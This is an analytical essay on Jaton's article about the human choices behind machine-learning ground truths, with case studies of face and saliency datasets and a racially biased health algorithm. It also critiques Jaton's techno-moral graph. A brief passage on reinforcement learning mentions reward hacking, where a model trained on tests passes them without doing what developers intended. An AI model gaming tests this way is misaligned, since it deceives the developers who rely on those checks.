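# Florian Jaton's "Assessing biases, relaxing moralism": how to examine the ground truths behind machine learning

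## What the article means by bias and by moralism

*Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* is a May 2021 article in the journal *Big Data & Society* by Florian Jaton, a sociologist who studies how people build algorithms. It is about machine learning, in which a computer infers rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer has written. Jaton argues that every machine learning system depends on biases, which people introduce when they decide what will count as a correct answer. He thinks others could examine these biases if developers recorded the doubts and alternatives behind each decision.

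Jaton told Ilana Gershon in an interview that he spent more than two years as a participant observer in a computer science laboratory that designed image-processing algorithms, and that he learned to program there so he could follow the work. He described this fieldwork at length in *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021). The article is theoretical and contains no new ethnography. Jaton admits that its main proposal, a chart for comparing projects, still needs testing.

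### Ground truth

A ground truth is a dataset of inputs paired with answers that its users treat as correct. Researchers use it to train an algorithm, to measure how well it works, or both. Jaton's example is a collection of photographs for face detection research that Yang, Luo and colleagues introduced in *WIDER FACE* (2015). It holds 32,203 images with 393,703 labeled faces. One annotator drew a rectangle around each face, and two other people checked it. Each rectangle is recorded as four numbers, its horizontal and vertical position and its width and height in pixels, which serve as the right answer for any face detector trained on the dataset.

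Yang and colleagues chose the rules behind the numbers. The rectangle has to fit tightly around the forehead, chin and cheeks. A partly hidden face still gets a rectangle, with an estimate of how much is hidden. A face of ten pixels or less that is very hard to recognize gets an "Ignore" flag.

A face detector's score depends heavily on which pictures and faces a benchmark's makers include. On AFW, an older benchmark of 205 images, the best detector had reached an average precision (a score that rewards finding faces and penalizes false alarms) of 97.2%. When Yang and colleagues ran four established detectors on their own dataset, WIDER FACE, none scored above 75% on the easiest part and all scored below 30% on the hardest. WIDER FACE later became the standard benchmark, according to *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022).

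Training a detector on these photographs is supervised learning, in which the program receives examples with the answers and its settings change until its output comes close to those answers. In unsupervised learning, the program receives data without answers and extracts regularities from them. Jaton argues that researchers still need a ground truth to show that an unsupervised method works. He looked at four papers on unsupervised image methods, all finalists for the best-paper award at a leading computer vision conference in 2019, and all four used existing ground-truth datasets to evaluate their methods.

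Jaton's four papers come from one field, and he concedes that he picked them rather arbitrarily, so they cannot support a claim about all of machine learning. He also sets aside reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. But he has since applied the same reasoning to generative AI. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, he writes that most generative AI relies on learning without labels, though developers still use prepared answers to evaluate it.

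### Why principles are not enough

Jaton opens the article with examples of harmful systems, including recommendation algorithms that favor racist and misogynist content and crime prediction scores that depend more on skin color than on criminal record. He writes that such biases "must be fiercely criticized and combated". Finding them takes both statistical work and what he calls moralism, a confident appeal to universal principles such as fairness and equality. Jaton describes moralism as crucial, although the word sounds like a reproach.

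Jaton objects that moralism sets a goal but supplies no procedure for reaching it. He relies on two papers for this point. The first, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed on what the shared principles meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

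Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why agreement on broad principles settles so little. Medicine also works from a few broad principles, but doctors have a long professional history and a shared aim, the health of the patient. Their ethics committees and licensing boards turn principles into decisions about cases, and the law can hold them to account. Mittelstadt found nothing comparable in AI development. Reasonable people define "fairness" differently, so an engineer whose employer demands fairness must still decide which kind. Meanwhile, the company's public commitment gives lawmakers a reason not to regulate.

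This is a good criticism of principles on their own, but it is weaker against principles in general, because a procedure can use them as its standard. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which appeared before Jaton's article, proposed that a company's internal auditors check a system against the company's declared principles before release. Jaton does not really deny this. He writes that moralism cannot achieve its ambitions by itself and needs new devices, procedures and habits to support it. "Relaxing" in his title means asking less of moral principle and adding to it.

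Jaton also worries that computer scientists who hear a demand to remove all bias may stop listening, because in their field a program without bias cannot learn. "A bias-free ML algorithm is an oxymoron," he writes. It is doubtful that many critics had made this demand. The guidelines that Jobin and colleagues collected refer to preventing "unwanted bias", and the company charters that *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* describes refer to "unfair bias". Jaton cites a *Nature* news story for the suggestion that all biases should be removed, but its opening, which appears in the Dukakis Institute's *The battle for ethical AI*, is about biases that reflect existing discrimination.

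The computer scientist Pedro Domingos is an example of the dismissive expert. Jaton quotes him for the view that machine learning cannot do without preconceived notions. A few months before Jaton's article came out, Domingos wrote in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), an essay for *The Spectator*, that algorithms were "mathematically incapable of bias" and that debiasing them meant adding bias. He knew the technical meaning of the word, but he objected to the critics' politics and expected their remedies to reduce accuracy, so a more careful vocabulary would hardly have persuaded him.

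### Why learning needs bias

The technical argument comes from machine learning pioneer Tom Mitchell's 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. As an invented example, suppose a program describes each patch of a photograph by three yes/no attributes: whether it is oval, whether it is symmetrical, and whether it has two dark spots where eyes might be. There are eight possible kinds of patch. Someone has labeled five of them, the four oval kinds and the kind with none of the attributes. The two oval kinds with dark spots are labeled as faces, and the other three as non-faces.

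Three kinds remain, none of them oval. A rule can class each one as a face or not, whatever it does with the other two, so eight different rules agree with all five labels:

| Unlabeled kind of patch | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | Rule 6 | Rule 7 | Rule 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical, dark spots | face | face | face | face | no | no | no | no |
| Symmetrical, no dark spots | face | face | no | no | face | face | no | no |
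| Not symmetrical, dark spots | face | no | face | no | face | no | face | no |

Each row contains "face" exactly four times, so the labels give no reason to class an unseen patch one way or the other. More labels would not change this, because with *n* attributes and *m* labeled kinds, 2^(2^*n* − *m*) rules still fit the labels, and half of them class any given unlabeled kind as a face. Mitchell concluded that an unbiased learner would do "no better than if it simply stored all the training instances" and looked up the answers.

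The program still needs a basis for choosing one rule. Its designers might make it favor rules that use a single attribute. That leaves only rule 3, which counts anything with two dark spots as a face. Or they might make it favor the most cautious rule, under which a patch must have everything the labeled faces have in common. That is rule 8, which requires an oval shape as well as dark spots. Both rules fit all five labels, and they give different answers for any patch that has two dark spots but isn't oval. Mitchell called this kind of preference a bias, and the usual name now is inductive bias.

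### From Mitchell to datasets

Jaton briefly extends Mitchell's point that learning needs bias to ground truths. A ground-truth dataset determines what a program learns, so he treats it as a store of biases and a striking illustration of Mitchell's point.

The step does not follow, because Mitchell's definition of bias leaves out agreement with the training examples. It covers only the other grounds on which a learner might prefer one generalization to another. Jaton quotes this definition in an endnote. Labels are part of the training examples, so when a ground-truth dataset is used for training, consistency with its labels is not bias in Mitchell's sense. In the face example, the five labels are the data, and the bias is whatever leads the program to rule 3 or to rule 8.

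So Jaton has broadened the term, as Gordon and desJardins did in 1995 when they quoted the same definition in a paper on how learning systems select their biases. There is nothing wrong with broadening it, but Mitchell's proof does not support the broader meaning. The proof shows only that five labels cannot settle the three remaining cases. A computer scientist could accept all of it and still insist that the five labels are not open to dispute because they simply record the facts.

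Jaton could keep his conclusion without Mitchell. The stronger argument for it, which needs no theorem, is that a standard of correctness has to come from outside the algorithm. A smudge ten pixels high doesn't determine whether a detector should report it as a face. Yang and colleagues decided that with a flag. If the annotator in the example had labeled one of the five patches the other way, eight other rules would have fitted instead of the eight in the table. An unsupervised method also needs an outside standard once someone tests it.

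Jaton calls these outside reference points contingent and sometimes arbitrary, but the room for choice varies a great deal. Two annotators will draw nearly the same rectangle around a large face that looks straight at the camera. They have more to decide when a tiny face appears in a crowd or a face appears on a billboard, because they must choose whether to count it at all. Someone who assesses a dataset should focus on these less clear cases.

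### One word with three meanings

"Bias" has now come up in three senses. An inductive bias is any basis, besides fit with the training examples, for preferring one generalization over another. A bias in Jaton's sense is a reference point from outside the algorithm that defines what the algorithm should learn or how people judge it. Some such reference point is necessary, but people can choose which one to use. A harmful bias is a systematic error or disparity that wrongs a group of people. This is close to what the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science means by "algorithmic bias" and to what most people mean when they complain of it. One face detector could have all three: a built-in preference for simple rules, a ground truth that leaves out tiny faces, and a tendency to miss people with dark skin.

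Jaton's use of the single word "bias" has some merit, because harmful bias can get in through the same decisions that make learning possible, and an engineer who thinks of labels as neutral will not look for it there. Most writers who have tried to clarify the vocabulary have instead distinguished between the word's meanings. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, surveyed its many uses and concluded that a bias at one step in making a model may or may not affect the bias of the finished model, sometimes for the worse and sometimes for the better. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) explains that technical standards bodies separate desired from unwanted bias and discuss social effects under the heading of fairness. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (2025) warns that mixing the technical and social meanings can undermine work on real harms, while *Studying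 Up Machine Learning Data* (2021) objects to the word as a distraction from questions of power.

There is a stronger case for separating bias in Jaton's sense, a reference point that every algorithm needs, from bias as discrimination. A company accused of discrimination can reply that all algorithms are biased, which is true in Jaton's sense but does not answer the charge. The article also offers no test for telling a harmful reference point from a merely necessary one. Jaton leaves that to statistical inquiry and to principles such as fairness, so his scheme depends on the moralism he wants to relax. A record of how developers chose their labels can show that they had an alternative, but someone still has to argue from a principle that their choice was unjust.

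## Finding the choices that decide what an algorithm learns

An assessor following Jaton's approach first looks for the decisions that determine which results a project counts as correct. Jaton calls the work of setting this standard ground-truthing. It includes everything from the first statement of the problem to the publication and use of a labeled dataset, but not the mathematics that connects inputs to answers or the writing of the code.

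Jaton divides ground-truthing into problematization, databasing and labeling. Problematization means deciding what problem the algorithm should solve. Databasing means collecting, selecting, cleaning and organizing the input data. Labeling means defining and producing the answers attached to the data, including hiring and paying the people who produce them. An assessor can ask what the developers chose in each of these activities and what else they could have chosen.

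Some projects define a problem, gather data and then arrange for labels. Others begin with whatever labeling they can get and adjust the problem to suit it, or start from data they already hold. An assessor should find out whether the problem, the data or the labels came first, because that starting point probably limited everything that followed.

### A detector for what catches the eye

In *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017), Jaton followed two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher from November 2013 to June 2014 as they were building a saliency detector, a program that picks out the parts of a photograph that first attract a viewer's attention. Such a program could help crop or compress pictures.

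People disagree about what stands out in a picture, so for years the field had no accepted set of right answers for ordinary photographs. Tie Liu and colleagues produced one in 2007 by narrowing the detector's task to finding the single most salient object. They collected 130,099 images from the web and kept 20,840 that they judged to contain just one. Three people drew a rectangle around the object in each picture. Liu and colleagues then dropped every picture whose rectangles did not overlap enough, leaving about 13,000. Their ground truth was consistent partly because they had removed the pictures that people disagreed about.

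The researchers whom Jaton followed thought that real photographs were more cluttered than this, and that existing detectors gave too little weight to faces. They wanted a program that could find several objects and faces in one picture, trace their outlines and rank them by importance. One of them thought they would be more likely to get published if they tried to beat the existing detectors at the accepted problem. But the new problem suited their skills, since one had worked on tracing outlines and another on detecting faces. It also depended on crowdsourcing, in which a company passes small paid tasks to many people online. With many labels for each picture, the researchers could calculate degrees of importance instead of a plain yes or no. They therefore defined the problem partly around the labels they could get, before any labeling had begun.

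The researchers chose 800 photographs for their data, mostly from Flickr. Faces appeared in 632 of them (79%), which gave an advantage to a program designed to notice faces. The researchers tried to leave out celebrities, and one of them objected to a basketball picture because he recognized some of the players and would have marked their faces for that reason. They also looked for a mixture of front and side views. A random sample of Flickr pictures would have been a better test of how the detector would perform on ordinary photographs.

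Thirty crowdworkers then drew rectangles around whatever caught their attention, which cost the laboratory about $950. The researchers had considered asking for exact outlines, but one of them expected this to be either "very sloppy" or too slow and expensive. Instead they overlaid the rectangles for each picture, used a standard formula to keep the areas where enough of them overlapped, and traced the outlines by hand. According to *The Constitution of Algorithms*, Jaton did this tracing himself with one of the researchers, so he helped make the ground truth he was studying. Thirty people are a small sample for representing human attention in general, and a different thirty might have marked different things.

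The researchers used some of the pictures to design the detector (250 according to Jaton's article, 200 according to his book) and the rest to test it. On the test pictures, the new detector clearly beat the published detectors they compared it with. The reviewers for a major conference rejected the paper, mainly because the researchers had tested the detector only on their own dataset. One of the researchers told Jaton that testing it on the older datasets made no sense, since most of them had no more than ten pictures with faces. A year later the team submitted the same dataset and detector to a smaller conference, this time presenting the dataset as the main contribution, and won the award for best short paper.

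Jaton goes too far when he concludes that detectors from ground truths with different targets can only be called different, not ranked. He expects that the older detectors would have won on the older datasets. Running every detector on both kinds of dataset would have tested this and measured any difference. It would also have shown the reviewers what was gained and lost by changing the definition of saliency. They were right to ask for this test, and an assessor should ask for it too.

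### A harmful choice of label

The same kind of choice can do real damage in medicine, whereas little depends on whether a saliency detector overlooks a face. Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to select patients for care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The records included the algorithm's scores, so the researchers could compare each score with the patient's actual health in the year it covered.

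The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care. Need is hard to measure, so the algorithm predicted the total cost of a patient's care, which is easier to measure. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and did not include race. It predicted cost about equally accurately for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

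But cost understated how ill Black patients were. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the obstacles poorer patients face in getting care, discrimination, and a distrust of medicine that has historical causes. The algorithm therefore rated patients who had received less care as healthier. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

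Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows the size of the gap, but no actual algorithm produced the 46.5% figure.

To test the effect of a different label, they trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data and changed only the target. For the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest, the table shows how much of each outcome they accounted for and how many of them were Black.

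| What the algorithm learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new algorithm was better at finding sick patients, though worse at finding expensive ones. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias, with Black patients having 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company to try a label that combined health and cost, the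 excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

This is strong evidence for looking at labels, since changing the target removed most of the disparity without requiring any other change to the algorithm. It also shows why an assessor should ask about alternatives even if the developers never considered any. Cost was the normal choice in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted it. Anyone who read a description of the algorithm could have asked why it predicted cost rather than illness, but researchers needed the medical records to show that the choice did harm, and how much.

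Some of these choices do not fit clearly under one of Jaton's three headings. Obermeyer and colleagues treat the use of cost as a choice of label, but they also discuss it as "problem formulation", because it replaced the question of who is ill with the question of who will be expensive. An assessor could therefore file it under labeling or problematization. The cutoff at the 97th percentile determined which patients the hospital put forward automatically, but it has no obvious place under any of the three headings.

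Jaton cites this study as an example of algorithmic oppression but misstates its finding. He writes of algorithms that "consider Black patients riskier than White patients". Black patients did have slightly higher scores on average, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th, but they were also considerably sicker, with 1.9 active chronic illnesses each against 1.2. High scores in this system brought extra care, and Black patients were harmed because their scores were too low for their needs. Someone who relied on Jaton's description would look for inflated scores and might try to lower them, which would make the harm worse.

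### The trap in the word "unsupervised"

Anyone who read how the algorithm worked could see the cost label. Outside standards are easier to miss when a method is called unsupervised, because the word suggests that nobody supplied any answers. Researchers like unsupervised methods partly because they want to avoid labels, which are expensive and can carry over the habits of the people who make them.

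Jaton uses four 2019 vision papers to correct this impression. They covered estimating a hand's position in three dimensions, separating pictured objects into parts, translating images from one style to another, and estimating optical flow, which is the movement of each point between two frames of a video. In the optical flow paper, Pengpeng Liu and colleagues trained their program without labels, but they judged it by comparing its estimates with the known movements in two benchmarks, Sintel and KITTI.

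These four papers show that researchers needed prepared answers to evaluate their methods, but not that they needed them for training. An error in a test set changes a program's score but not what the program has learned. A benchmark can still influence the design indirectly if researchers try several versions and keep the one with the best score. Jaton believes that different benchmarks would have led to different algorithms. This kind of selection may be how that would happen, but the papers do not test it.

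Jaton also describes the benchmark labels as human-produced, which isn't always so. Sintel is a computer-animated film, and the true movement of each point comes from the software that made it, so nobody had to annotate the frames. In this case, an assessor would learn more by asking about the data, especially whether a fantasy cartoon resembles the videos people will use the program on.

In *Unsupervised by any other name* (2019), Bechmann and Bowker found outside standards in a project that had no benchmark. To learn what subjects people saw in their Facebook news feeds, they used a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. The program needed no labels, but the researchers had to tell it how many topics to find. They already had an idea of what a meaningful group would look like when they cleaned the data. Afterward, they interpreted the program's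 groups by hand and assigned them to broader categories. They also list translating posts into a single language among the choices that can hide differences between people.

Jaton turned "ground truth" into "ground-truthing" because of cases like this, where there is no dataset of right answers but people still decide whether the results are right. The broader term makes the claim that every useful algorithm involves ground-truthing close to true by definition, since anyone who uses a program for a purpose judges its results by some outside standard. The claim becomes informative when an assessor can name a choice and show that a different one would have changed the result. Bechmann and Bowker name the choices, but they offer the project as an illustration and do not measure the effect of, for example, using a different number of topics. Obermeyer and colleagues did measure the effect of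 a choice, so their study is the better model for an assessment.

### Generative AI and learning from rewards

In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Jaton uses an image generator as his example of generative AI, which produces new text or images. He describes it as a combination of self-supervised algorithms, which find their targets in the data itself, and supervised algorithms that remove noise. The example is weak because nobody needs to label anything for the noise removal. An image generator of this type learns to remove noise that the training software has added to a picture, and the software already has the original picture, or the noise it added, as the right answer. Captions would have made the point better, because a generator that responds to written requests usually learns from pictures paired with text, and in many cases a person wrote that text.

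Language models, the programs behind chatbots, begin in a similar way. They learn to predict the next piece of a text, which needs no labeling because the text contains the answer. Developers still choose which texts to include, how to filter them and how often to repeat them, so databasing affects what a language model learns even at this stage.

Later stages of training depend much more directly on outside judgments. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to give better answers. Jaton left this technique out of his article, and his essay does not discuss it either. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same request and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and its predictions become the reward for the language model.

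Jaton's questions apply easily to this method. An assessor can ask whether "preferred" is a good substitute for "true" or "helpful", much as one could ask whether cost was a good substitute for need. It also matters which requests the developers used, who compared the answers, and what instructions those people had. This method supports Jaton's argument more strongly than the vision papers, which used labels only for evaluation, because the preferences shape the model's behavior during training.

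In another method, a computer grades the answers. It may compare the solution to a mathematical problem with a stored answer, which is a ground truth in the ordinary sense. Or it may run code against a set of tests. The tests are an outside standard that somebody chose, but they do not include code that passes them.

Jaton writes that algorithms "do not create so much as retrieve what has already been supplied". This fairly describes the saliency detector, which tried to reproduce outlines that its makers had drawn. It is less accurate for a model that learns by passing tests, because the model may find a solution that nobody supplied, or a way to pass without doing what the developers wanted. An assessor of such a model should examine what the tests check and what they leave out.

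## Recording doubts and comparing projects

Once an assessor has found the choices behind a ground truth, it helps to know which alternatives the developers rejected and why. Jaton thinks few projects record this. He wants developers to keep such a record as they work, and he proposes a chart for comparing the records of different projects. The choices worth recording are what he calls "genuine options", a term he borrows from the American philosopher William James.

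### What counts as a genuine option

In *The Will to Believe*, a lecture in defense of religious faith, James called a decision between two hypotheses an option, and a genuine option if it was living, forced and momentous. In a living option, both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities, so the same choice can be living for one person and dead for another. In a forced option, the person must take one of the two alternatives. Choosing whether to go out with or without an umbrella isn't forced, because the person can stay at home, but choosing whether to accept a given truth or go without it is. An option is momentous if the chance is unlikely to come again, a lot depends on it and the decision can't be reversed, as in James's example of an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole.

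Jaton uses the term more loosely, for "choices to be made in the heat of the moment" that open different futures. Near the end of his article he comes closer to James when he writes of doubts about an action that is "necessary, irremediable, and imminent". But he never applies James's three tests to an actual design choice, and many design choices would fail them.

The image-processing researchers Jaton followed had to decide whether crowdworkers should draw rectangles or exact outlines. Both options were "living" in James's sense, and the project needed labels either way. The choice was hardly momentous, though, because the laboratory could have paid for another round of labeling. James thought that such reversible options "abound in the scientific life". A chemist who spends a year on a hypothesis that comes to nothing loses only time. A labeling choice gets harder to reverse once other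 people build on the dataset, and its makers can't know in advance whether that will happen.

The developers of the hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness may not have faced a genuine option in James's sense. If they never thought of predicting illness, it was not a living option for them, and a faithful record of their doubts would have left out the choice that caused the harm.

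James was also less fond of hesitation than Jaton is. He argued that when evidence cannot settle a genuine option, people have to decide anyway, and that leaving the question open is also a decision with risks. He compared the permanent doubter to a man who never proposes to a woman because he isn't sure she will turn out to be an angel. He advised waiting for evidence on ordinary questions of fact. But he thought moral questions cannot wait, because science can find out what exists but cannot compare the worth of things.

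An assessor can use this distinction. Researchers used medical records to answer a factual question, which label finds the sickest patients. More data will not settle whether a hospital should put those patients ahead of the most expensive ones, because that is a moral question.

### Morality as shared hesitation

Jaton thinks morality occurs when people stop over a genuine option and look into it together. He contrasts this with Kant's view, which he summarizes as the claim that a moral experience makes sense only under a universal and necessary law. A Kantian engineer would ask whether a choice complies with that law, while Jaton's would start from a scruple about something in the project and try to find out what depends on it.

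While people have doubts about a means, they treat it as an end. A crowdsourcing company, a dataset or a performance measure is normally a means of finishing the algorithm, and nobody gives it much thought. Suppose one of the image-processing researchers had asked who their thirty crowdworkers were and how much of the laboratory's $950 reached them. The company itself would have become a subject of inquiry, along with its fees, wages and working conditions. Afterward the researchers might have kept the company or changed it, and it would have become a means again. Jaton's own examples come from daily life, such as a driver who begins to have scruples about a car and soon connects it with workers in northern France and birds caught in oil spills.

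Inquiries like these involve other people, so Jaton agrees with the French philosopher Émilie Hache that "one cannot be moral on one's own". People regularly discuss doubts in some workplaces, while other workplaces stifle them. He suspects that many machine learning projects ignore doubts, partly because of the race to innovate and publish, but he credits the laboratories and companies that have let outsiders in to document how they work.

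This view gives an assessor something to look for, since people who have investigated a doubt can usually show what they did. But it doesn't separate moral doubts from practical ones. The image-processing researchers hesitated over outlines because of quality and cost. They were choosing between two possible datasets, so the episode fits Jaton's description, but nobody was worried about wronging anyone. The definition also doesn't require the group to reach a decent answer, so "diligence" would be a better name than "morality" for what he describes.

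### The techno-moral graph

Jaton's "techno-moral graph" turns these hesitations into numbers. Whenever a doubt comes up, someone on the project writes down the alternatives, how the group investigated them and what it decided. Each documented option counts as one point. The team adds up its points under problematization, databasing and labeling, marks the three totals on three axes and joins the marks into a triangle. Readers must be able to consult the document behind every point.

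Jaton's account of the image-processing laboratory contains enough to start a graph, though he does not draw one for a real project. The researchers debated whether to take on the accepted problem or define a new one, which would give them a point for problematization. Their argument over a basketball picture with recognizable players belongs under databasing, and the decision between rectangles and outlines belongs under labeling.

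Jaton accepts that compulsory graphs would require "dedicated moral secretaries" to keep the records. He hopes that evaluators could then base their judgments on the graphs. He also suggests that the extra work might replace the effort that now goes into hiding biases. That seems optimistic, because a team that never discussed its labels has put no effort into hiding biases, so for that team the secretary's work would be extra. Jaton calls the device speculative and concedes that it may seem "fussy, even bureaucratic".

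Jaton compares his chart to an earlier one in *A Note on Socio-Technical Graphs*, where Latour, Mauguin and Teil (1992) mapped how people and things come together in the history of a technology, and how some of them replace others. They also calculated indicators from the maps. Jaton quotes their hope that such an instrument would provide "a quick and easy comparative basis for many narratives".

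In *Reading:: Social Studies of Science v22 (1993)*, a blog post about the journal issue in which the earlier graphs appeared, Spinuzzi (2003) describes a problem with counting allies. A reviewer objected that the side with more allies does not always win. American Bell was a small company, but it had a few unassailable patents and beat Western Union. Latour and colleagues replied that the patents had brought the whole legal system into Bell's network, making it the longer one. Spinuzzi calls this reply an escape hatch, because a critic could find further allies behind Western Union in the same way, and there is no rule for where to stop.

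Jaton's graph has the same difficulty, because a secretary could count the image-processing researchers' policy on celebrities and their argument over the basketball picture as one option or as two. Other critics of the 1992 graphs pointed out that many of the texts behind them reconstructed events afterward. Latour answered that the graphs compared people's accounts and were not meant to show what had gone on in their minds. That defense is reasonable for a historian's tool but awkward for a measure of morality, because a team that doubted a great deal and wrote little down would get a low score.

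### Three projects with the same total

Jaton writes that there is more morality when "the surface of the map is larger", but he gives no formula for the surface. The choice of formula can reverse the result, as an invented example shows. In this example, which is not Jaton's, projects A, B and C have each documented twelve genuine options.

P, D and L are the totals for problematization, databasing and labeling. If the axes lie flat on a page, 120 degrees apart, the large triangle consists of three smaller ones, each between two axes. The one between P and D has an area of ½ × P × D × sin 120°, or (√3/4)PD, so the whole triangle has an area of (√3/4)(PD + DL + LP). But Jaton also describes the space as three-dimensional. If the axes are at right angles to one another, the triangle has an area of ½√(P²D² + D²L² + L²P²).

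| Project | Problematization | Databasing | Labeling | Total | Area on flat axes | Area in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20.8 | 13.9 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 15.6 | 18.0 |
| C | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Project A looks more moral than Project B on the flat chart but less moral in three dimensions. Project C has an area of zero in both, although its developers investigated as many doubts as the others. A fourth project with only one doubt on each axis would score higher than C, with an area of 1.3 on the flat chart or 0.9 in three dimensions.

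How a secretary files an option also affects the area. Some choices, like the use of cost in the hospital algorithm, fit under more than one heading. If a secretary moves one of Project B's options from problematization to labeling, the project's totals become 5, 6 and 1. Its flat area rises from 15.6 to 17.8 and its area in three dimensions falls from 18.0 to 15.5, although the project itself has not changed. It would be safer to print the three totals side by side and leave out the area.

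### What a count can and cannot do

Developers can also distort the totals. If they know that someone will count their doubts, they can invent a few, or split one decision about crowdworkers into separate entries for recruitment, numbers and pay. But they may have a reason to record fewer doubts, since a record showing that a company foresaw a harm could help someone sue it.

A point does not reflect the decision that followed. If the makers of the hospital algorithm had debated cost and illness at length, documented the debate well and then chosen cost, they would have earned the same point as a team that chose illness.

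A project's size also distorts the comparison. A dataset of medical images from twenty countries raises more questions than one from a single clinic, so its makers will probably document more options even if they are less careful. Dividing the number of options documented by the number each project faced would correct for this, but that would require listing every option, including those nobody noticed.

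Jaton partly anticipates this, writing that the graphs "would have no value by themselves" and that readers would have to consult the documents to judge how serious the investigations were. This deals with padding, provided that somebody reads everything. But a reader who has done so has little use for the count, because they already know more than it could show. Jaton also wants the graph to have a "binding effect" on developers, but they have more reason to inflate the number when more depends on it.

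The count still helps show where to look. Project C has zeros for databasing and labeling, so an assessor would know to ask about its data and labels, whatever the documents on its problem contain. A list of documents under three headings would show the same thing without suggesting that one project is more moral than another.

### How much developers wrote down

The records are the more valuable part of the proposal. When Jaton was writing, many researchers did not document even the basic facts about their labels. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019) examined 164 papers, most of them about training programs to classify Twitter posts. In 74 of them, the researchers had obtained new labels from people. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) did the same for 200 papers from the natural sciences, medicine, the social sciences and the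 humanities, and found 45 with new human labels. The table shows how many of these papers left out each piece of information.

| Missing from the paper | Twitter papers (74) | Papers from many fields (45) |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the labeling | 24% | 42% |
| How many people did it | 45% | 64% |
| Whether several people labeled the same items | 46% | 69% |
| What instructions they had | 47% | 49% |
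| Whether they had any training | 85% | 84% |
| A link to the labeled data | 89% | 89% |

None of the 11 Twitter papers that used crowdworkers reported the workers' pay. Some gaps are less serious than they look, since a simple task may need no training and researchers may have done careful work without describing it. The two samples come from different fields, so the table is not evidence of a decline.

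The figures are also old: the papers in the second sample came out between 2013 and 2018, so they show the habits Jaton was reacting to, and an assessor cannot use them to judge what developers document today. Jaton cites the first study when he complains that few authors describe the alternatives they had. Geiger and colleagues did not check whether papers described alternatives, though it is a fair guess that researchers who don't say who labeled their data also won't describe the labels they rejected.

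Judging by the second study, doubts would probably also be hard to count consistently. At least four trained people read each paper with a fixed list of questions, most of them about whether the paper gave a particular fact. Before they discussed their answers, they all agreed only 48% of the time on average. Geiger and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because someone had missed a passage, and that discussion usually settled them. A secretary counting genuine options would have no such list and would first have to decide what counts as a doubt.

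### Whether a record changes what people notice

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, standard documents that describe a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, labeling and suitable uses. Datasheets overlap with the record Jaton wants, but they are mainly meant to describe the finished dataset. A datasheet for the image-processing project would record that thirty people drew rectangles. Jaton's record would also include the fact that the researchers had considered outlines, and why they decided against them.

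In her doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), Karen Boyd tested whether a datasheet helps its readers. She gave an invented assignment to 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it. In the assignment, a chain of jewelry stores wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognize repeat offenders and suspicious behavior. The participants received 171 photographs, selected so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 participants chosen at random. Everyone worked for up to about 25 minutes while thinking aloud, and she interviewed them afterward.

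Ten of the 11 people with a datasheet read at least part of it. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical issue while working, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. This is encouraging but weak evidence. With groups this small, a gap at least as large would occur by chance about one time in five even if datasheets made no difference (Fisher's exact test). Boyd's datasheet also stated that the pictures were mostly of white men and that the people in them had not necessarily consented, so it pointed readers to two of the problems she had planted. And she ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about race and policing.

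Boyd had expected to time the moment when each participant recognized a problem. She often couldn't, because some people called face recognition "scary" early on and only gradually worked out what bothered them. Jaton's graph depends on separating such moments well enough to count them.

A point on a techno-moral graph would also reveal little about the quality of a decision. Two of her participants noticed the shortage of dark-skinned faces and thought of darkening the photographs of white people. Each would earn one point, although one dropped the idea after reflecting that facial features differ too and the other looked for a way to automate it.

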